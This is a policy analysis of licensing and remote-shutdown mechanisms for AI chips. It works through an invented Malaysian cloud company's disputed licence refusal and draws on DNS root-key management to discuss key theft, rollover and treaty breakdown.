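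The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, since any software that answers outside messages can be attacked. An attacker who compromised a location tracker might, at worst, learn where a company keeps its chips or gain access to its network. An off-switch is riskier because a successful attacker could stop the chips. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms, which is sensible, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

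Supporters also stress that the bill leaves the method open and protects data centres that keep their chips offline, because those owners can choose audits, but in practice Commerce makes that choice. To reassure people worried about surveillance, the Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips remain in authorised places. This also puts the burden of proof on the companies, and that burden would become much heavier if a later law made a shutdown the consequence of failing the same test.

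### China and other buyers

China objected to hardware controls on AI chips before the United States had required any. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China weeks earlier. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or be remotely disabled. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had backdoors.

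The regulators had reason to be suspicious, because American lawmakers were openly discussing both powers at the time, but that isn't evidence that the H20 had either of them. Beijing also had reason to exaggerate. It has used American export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip companies, such as Biren and Moore Threads, and fear of Nvidia's chips helps those companies find customers.

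CSIS expects some governments and companies in Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia to start looking for alternatives too. Its closest example is the American F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly because of concern about US control through its software. Cost was another reason, so the case doesn't show how much the software mattered. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device backed by the US National Security Agency that gave the government access to the keys. European and Asian companies advertised their products as free of it, and American companies lost business.

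The Standard reports that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power there. Even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers could find it harder to expand. Under a licensing system, a rule that broad could also stop the chips it already has from working.

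A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the fear of a cut-off should matter to a buyer. Suppose a chip lasts five years, and at the start of each year there is a chance *q* that a political dispute stops it for good. On average, the buyer gets this share of the chip's working life:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}(1-q)^t$$

With *q* at 1%, the buyer keeps 97% of the chip's expected work. At 5% it keeps 86%, so a rival chip with no off-switch would be as good a buy at the same price if it did 86% as much work. Chinese chips seem to fall far short of that. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the Chip Security Act, circulated an estimate that the leading American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. If that is right and the prices are equal, *q* would have to reach about 49% before Huawei's chip became the better choice. American officials could therefore make buyers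 much more worried about a shutoff before losing many of them for that reason alone.

A dispute between two countries could stop every licensed chip in one of them within weeks, including those used by hospitals and the tax office. A cautious ministry might reasonably run its essential services on slower chips that need no license, and keep the faster licensed ones for work that can wait.

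## A disputed shutdown worked through, from refusal to restoration

Tasik Cloud is an invented company in Malaysia that rents out 10,000 licensed AI chips at $2 per chip per hour. A US regulator issues its licences, which last 6.8 days each, and Tasik holds no reserves. Assume the law requires the regulator to give written reasons for a refusal and to decide an appeal within 45 days. The refusal would stand during the appeal unless a reviewing officer granted a stay. No such law exists, but apart from the firm deadline, its terms are close to those for export licences.

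For three weeks, 400 of Tasik's chips haven't answered location pings. An informant has told the regulator that a Tasik director offered servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. Tasik denies selling any. These facts fit three quite different stories:

- In the honest error, a new firewall is blocking the pings and the informant has repeated a rumour. All 400 chips are in the building.
- In the political abuse, the chips are also in the building. Officials know their evidence is weak, but their government is in a trade dispute with Malaysia and wants leverage.
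- In the real diversion, the director has sold the 400 chips, put dummies in the racks, and forwards the licence files to the buyer every week.

### From refusal to ruling

On day 0 every chip loads a fresh licence, and that afternoon the regulator writes to tell Tasik that it won't sign another. The letter lists the 400 device IDs and the dates of the missed pings, and summarises the informant's claim without naming the informant. The regulator refuses licences for all 10,000 chips because the claim concerns a director.

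By day 1, Tasik's engineers have found that the pings stopped in the week they installed the firewall. On day 2, the company sends the regulator its firewall records and a fresh attestation from each of the 400 chips, offers to let an inspector in, and asks for a stay.

The reviewing officer gives an interim decision on day 4. A smuggler could have extracted the chips' keys and put them on decoys, so the officer orders an inspection for day 12 and refuses to stay the shutdown. Refusing the stay is reasonable for the 400 chips, but not for the other 9,600, which have answered every ping. A 45-day shutdown would cost Tasik $864,000 in rent if it covered only the 400 chips, and $21.6 million if it covered the whole fleet.

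Tasik could hardly object to the narrower refusal. If it had really lost its 400 chips, it would lose nothing more when their licences ended, and if it still had them, it could produce them. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem between states, in which a government reports chips missing and its rivals suspect it has hidden them. They suggest that provably denying licences to those chips would help rebuild confidence.

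After 6.8 days the whole fleet halts. One of Tasik's tenants is a hospital group that uses 300 chips to help read scans, and its doctors go back to reading them unaided.

On day 12 the inspector opens the racks and tests each of the 400 chips with a job that a decoy couldn't finish in time. Petrie's chips can't run anything without a licence, so the regulator first has to sign 400 one-hour licences. Every chip passes in the version of the case where the dispute began with an honest error. In the version where chips were diverted, the inspector finds decoys, and only the director's part in the sale is still in doubt.

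In the political version, the chips also pass, but on day 13 the regulator announces a new concern, perhaps about a tenant's investor. If a regulator changes its reason as soon as the owner has answered it, that is probably the best sign of abuse an outside reviewer will get. The law should therefore hold the regulator to the reasons in its first letter. The regulator could still open a new case on new grounds, with new notice, but the licences would stay in force in the meantime.

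In the honest-error case, the regulator rules for Tasik on day 45, the last day allowed. It then has to sign 10,000 new licences. Under the minimum-firmware rule in the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, chips that sat idle through a firmware update would need to install it before they could start. Tasik then restarts its machines, and the tenants who haven't left reload their work.

The regulator must also correct its list of approved owners. If the old flag is still on the list, the chips will stop again in 6.8 days. The ruling should therefore bar a second refusal on the same facts.

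### Licence length and the appeal

Tasik loses $480,000 for each day its chips are idle:

$$10{,}000\ \text{chips}\times\$2\times24\ \text{hours}=\$480{,}000$$

The chip user learned of the refusal just as its last licences began, so its chips were idle for 38.2 days of the 45-day appeal and it lost $18.3 million. If it had learned of the refusal as those licences expired, the chips would have been idle for all 45 days and it would have lost $21.6 million. Seven reserve licences per chip, or 70,000 files in all, would have covered the appeal in either case, because seven licences used one after another last 47.6 days.

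Longer licences change these figures a great deal. The last column of the table shows how much computing the fleet could still do if, in an emergency, the regulator stopped signing licences just after every chip had loaded one. The calculation assumes no reserves, a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Licence length | Loss if notice comes as the last licence starts | Loss if notice comes as it ends | Reserves needed per chip | Operations after an emergency stop |
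|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 days | $18.3 million | $21.6 million | 7 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 days | $7.2 million | $21.6 million | 2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 90 days | None | $21.6 million | 1 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A longer licence helps the owner only if notice comes early. The regulator should therefore have to say, when it issues a licence, whether it expects to renew it.

O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Tasik's fleet would need 289 days to perform that many operations, so even a 90-day licence would leave it well short. A company with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days. Licences could therefore reasonably last longer for owners of smaller fleets.

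This comparison covers only training runs that start from scratch. A developer might be two days from finishing a dangerous model when the emergency begins, or might already have one running on a few hundred chips. Even a 6.8-day licence would expire too late in either case, so the regulator would have to ask the police or the cloud company to cut the power.

Short licences with several reserves fit the appeal period more closely than long ones. An owner with 6.8-day licences and seven reserves can run for at most 54 days after a refusal, counting the current licence, while an owner with 90-day licences and one reserve can run for up to 180 days. Frequent renewal is a burden for data centres that keep their chips offline, but Petrie and colleagues suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

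Both arrangements still give a smuggler as much time as an honest owner. Only a faster appeal helps the owner without this drawback. The inspector settled the question of location on day 12. A ruling on day 13 would have required two reserve licences instead of seven and limited the worst-case loss to $6.2 million.

### Nine safeguards in three versions of the case

Most of the safeguards that people might add to a licensing law help an innocent Tasik and also help a guilty one.

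| Safeguard | Honest error | Political abuse | Real diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal unless officials give reasons | Helps if the refusal was an oversight | Prevents silent delay, but not a false reason | Harms if officials miss the date, which gives the buyer another week |
| Stay | Helps greatly | Helps if the officer is independent | Harms, since the diverted chips keep running |
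| Reserve licences | Help | Help greatly | Harm, since the buyer can use them too |
| Reduced-speed operation | Helps partly | Helps partly | Harms partly |
| Exemption for essential services | Helps the hospitals, but hardly Tasik | Helps the hospitals, but makes abuse easier to defend | Harms if a smuggler can fake a hospital tenant |
| Separate investigator and judge | Helps | Helps if the government can't dismiss the judge | Harms slightly through delay |
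| Public log of refusals | Exposes errors, but hurts Tasik's name | Helps | Warns other sellers, but also the buyer |
| Expiry of emergency orders | Helps | Helps unless renewal is routine | Harms if the inquiry takes longer than the order |
| Compensation | Helps, though late | Helps Tasik, but may not deter a government | Harms if it makes officials timid |

#### Reserves and stays

Reserve licences are the best protection against a hostile government, because nobody can recall a file that the owner already has. But in the diversion, the director can send the buyer seven reserve files for each of the 400 chips.

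The regulator could instead sign the reserves in advance and deposit them with a court or another neutral custodian, which would release them if the reviewing officer granted a stay. The regulator then couldn't defeat a stay by failing to sign, and the smuggler would get nothing unless a stay was granted. The custodian would have to be outside the regulator's control.

Each licence must have a higher number than the last, so loading an interim licence can make an owner's reserves unusable. If Tasik holds reserves numbered 101 to 107 and loads an interim licence numbered 108, the chip will reject all seven reserves. The owner should therefore use its reserves in order before loading anything newer.

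Short interim licences also use up the chip's permanent memory. If a chip has 100 spare bits to last its whole life and each licence uses one, 45 days of two-day licences would use 23 of them.

#### Slower chips and hospitals

At half speed, Tasik might earn half its usual rent and lose up to $10.8 million instead of $21.6 million, while the buyer in Shenzhen would keep half the computing power of the 400 chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention a more selective method, which limits only one function of the chip. For example, a regulator could slow the traffic between chips. This would cripple a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data. The hospitals could still read scans if their software fits on a single chip, but tenants whose finished models need several chips would be slowed too.

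The regulator could also exempt the hospitals' 300 chips. It should name those chips before any dispute starts, so that an accused company can't avoid a shutdown by falsely claiming that hospitals depend on its chips. Aarne and Petrie consider a broader version of this, in which states could veto the work of research chips while deployment chips, particularly those in critical systems, kept running under rules that prevented their use for research.

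Even without a formal exemption, Tasik could keep the hospitals going for a long time on very few licences, because stored licences don't expire. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips had one reserve licence and Tasik used them only for the hospitals, moving the work to fresh chips as each set ran out. The service would last for

$$\frac{10{,}000\times6.8}{300}\approx227\ \text{days}$$

A smuggler could save up computing time in the same way. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk for cycle counters and suggest requiring usage reports.

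In the political version, the exemption may make a government more willing to cut off a cloud company, because it will face much less public anger if hospitals are spared. That would still be a poor reason to leave patients without a service.

#### Judges and logs

If the official who recruited the informant also hears the appeal, she can reverse a wrongful shutdown only by admitting her own mistake. A separate judge would need perhaps a day or two to read the file, which is an acceptable delay even in the diversion case.

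A public log would help most against political abuse, since it would make a run of refusals against one country's companies easy to see. But an issuer could leave refusals out of the log, so it should give every applicant a signed receipt. An owner with a receipt but neither a licence nor a published refusal could then prove that the issuer had ignored the application.

Secretly issued licences are harder to detect. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proving that nobody signed a given update would probably require evidence from every device that contains the secret key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a secure processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs, so that a missing number would point to a secret signature.

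Tasik might prefer not to be named in the log during the appeal, because customers may leave a company that the government suspects of smuggling. The issuer could publish the ground and the country immediately and add the company's name after the ruling, which would also avoid alerting the buyer.

#### Emergency orders

A 14-day emergency order that stopped 100,000 chips would cost their owners about $67 million at Tasik's prices, and most of those owners would have done nothing wrong. Such an order should expire on a fixed date unless a different body renews it on new evidence.

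A halted chip doesn't restart just because an order expires, so the law should require the issuer to program its signing server to pause and then resume signing on the expiry date without anyone's approval. If a real emergency outlasted the order, officials would have to persuade the second body before the order expired.

#### Compensation

Having to repay rent lost to wrongful refusals from its own budget would probably lead the regulator to refuse only the chips it finds suspicious. Suppose a third of its refusals turned out to be wrong. Refusing Tasik's whole fleet for 45 days would have an expected cost of $7.2 million, compared with $288,000 for refusing the 400 suspicious chips.

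A fund could spread the cost among owners. If the issuer wrongly stopped a fleet of Tasik's size for 45 days once a year, the owners of 100,000 licensed chips would have to contribute $216 per chip, or 1.2% of what a chip earns in a year at $2 an hour. The fund should pay only owners who win on the facts, so that a smuggler who wins because the regulator missed a deadline gets its licences back but no money.

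A government in a trade war may consider $21.6 million cheap, but the payment would still keep Tasik in business if it came soon enough.

### When the issuer can't sign

A technical failure at the issuer could stop far more chips than any refusal. If renewals are spread evenly through the week and no chip has a reserve licence, a one-day outage stops about 15% of chips and a three-day outage stops 44%. One reserve licence per chip would prevent these stoppages during outages of up to 6.8 days. An issuer that considers seven reserve licences too generous should still allow one.

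The loss or theft of the signing key would be much worse. Petrie and colleagues listed both as open questions in 2024. The organisations that run the internet's naming system have dealt with a similar problem since 2010, and their methods are the best available precedent.

#### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Resolvers, the machines that look up these addresses for users, check digital signatures to detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts from one root key. ICANN controls the secret half, and each resolver stores the public half, much as a chip stores its issuer's public number.

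ICANN alone can't use the secret half. The *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a device that holds a live key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, which runs the system's other main key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings to a planned ceremony the key to a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the signing operation. The officer watches the ceremony and afterwards attests publicly to how it went.

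A second group, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keeps shares of a recovery key in case the signing devices fail. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists holders from Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, and stand-ins from countries such as Morocco, Taiwan and the Netherlands. No single disaster or government is likely to reach all of them.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008, shows a more radical arrangement in which several operators would each have held a fragment of the root key itself. Under the present system, the officers control access to the key, but ICANN operates it. The officers can prevent a secret signing, but they don't make policy. A committee from ICANN and PTI manages the practice statement, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2024). A chip issuer that copied the ceremonies would therefore be well protected against thieves and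 rogue employees, but the people attending them couldn't correct an unfair refusal.

A chip issuer also couldn't hold a ceremony for every weekly licence. The DNS avoids this by using two keys. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, ICANN uses its key for relatively few signatures and rarely changes it, while Verisign uses its working key for many more and changes it every 90 days. A chip issuer could likewise keep a master key under guard and use it four times a year to approve a new working key, which would sign the licences.

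A stolen working key would be useful for at most 90 days, provided the chips could detect when it expired. Petrie's firmware design counts cycles and has no calendar, so chips using it couldn't detect the expiry. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues includes a secure clock, which would make this possible.

#### Teaching a chip a new key

ICANN has just replaced the root key for the second time. It published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. A resolver that sees a new key adopts it if it is still published with valid signatures after 30 days. The wait gives people time to notice a false key. Administrators can also install the key by hand or get it in a software update.

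On 11 October 2026 the new key began signing on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that it was assessing problems reported by some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

The long preparation was sensible, given what had gone wrong before. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that the operators postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because signals from resolvers suggested that some weren't ready. Some software developers had neglected to add the new key. In 2021 the pandemic forced the officers to attend ceremonies remotely. In 2023 ICANN generated a new key and then had to retire it because the devices protecting it were no longer supported.

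A chip could receive a new key in a similar way without a network link. The issuer would put the new public key inside each ordinary licence and sign the licence with the old key. After receiving the same new key in five licences in a row, which would take about 34 days of running, the chip would store it and accept licences signed with either key. The old reserve licences would stop working once the chips rejected the old key, so the issuer would replace every owner's reserves before telling the chips to reject it.

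Existing chips probably don't have enough spare memory for this, since a typical fingerprint of a public number takes 256 bits. They would have to get the new number in a firmware update, which puts the chip maker in charge of the change.

Chips can also miss the announcement of a new key. A DNS resolver can fail to adopt the new key if it loses its stored data during a migration or update, according to Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery*. A chip that spent the changeover in a warehouse, or idle during an appeal like Tasik's, would also fail to adopt it. The issuer would have to keep the old key for years to sign a message telling each late chip to trust the new one.

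New chips could avoid much of this by leaving the factory with two issuer numbers, one for the everyday key and one for a standby key held by different custodians. A message signed with the standby key would permanently change one bit in the chip, making the chip reject the everyday key. This would work even if every copy of the everyday key were lost. But if both keys used the same kind of mathematics, a quantum computer that could break one could also break the other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends signatures that could resist a quantum computer.

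#### A stolen key

Replacing a stolen key works better for the internet than it would for chips. The operator of a resolver has good reason to install the new key because they want to reject forged answers, but a smuggler with a supply of forged licences would want to keep the old key. Honest owners would switch, while the chips the issuer most wanted to stop would go on accepting the old key.

A clock in the chip would limit the damage by making the stolen key expire. Without one, the issuer could only try to find the chips by other means. The issuer should still replace the key gradually, accepting both the old and new keys while honest owners change over. Rejecting the old key overnight would stop thousands of those owners but very few smugglers.

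#### Abolition and capture

A legislature might abolish the issuer or let its funding lapse. If nobody took over the signing key, every chip without reserve licences would stop within a week. The issuer's founding law should name a successor and let custodians release reserve licences until the successor starts signing. A baseline ruleset would also keep chips working, though the version in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would slow them down.

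A country that wanted to end licensing altogether could have the chip maker publish firmware without the licence check. For chips with the issuer's number fixed in the circuit, the issuer could publish its secret key. Every owner could then sign licences for its own chips, and nobody could reverse this.

In a capture, the issuer keeps working, but a new government uses it against critics or foreign companies. At the DNS root, five of the seven Crypto Officers could block a signing by staying away. If custodians stayed away from a captured chip issuer, they would stop every honest owner's chips, which might be what the government wanted. They would need a way to keep chips running, such as control of the reserve licences and the standby key.

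But the custodians could then abuse their own power, and might decide that any government they disliked had captured the issuer. The law should specify when they can act. A failure to obey a court's stay within 48 hours would be a good trigger, because anyone can verify it.

#### A broken treaty

Suppose nine states share the power to sign licences, each licence needs six signatures, and four states leave. The remaining five can't license anybody, and they can't lower the threshold if that also takes six signatures. To prepare for this, the members could sign an update with a lower threshold when they set up the treaty, and leave it with custodians who would release it only after a withdrawal.

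Aarne and Petrie describe a more hostile version, in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to approve the next update to the shared rules. When the old rules expire, everyone else's chips lock down. Letting the other states extend the old rules would prevent this. But if one state's signature is enough to do so, a member could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

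A lower threshold for renewals would help here too. The rules might let five of the nine states renew licences for up to 90 days, which would give the members time to negotiate while companies such as Tasik stayed open. If four states had already left, all five remaining states would have to agree, so any one of them could still let the chips stop by refusing.
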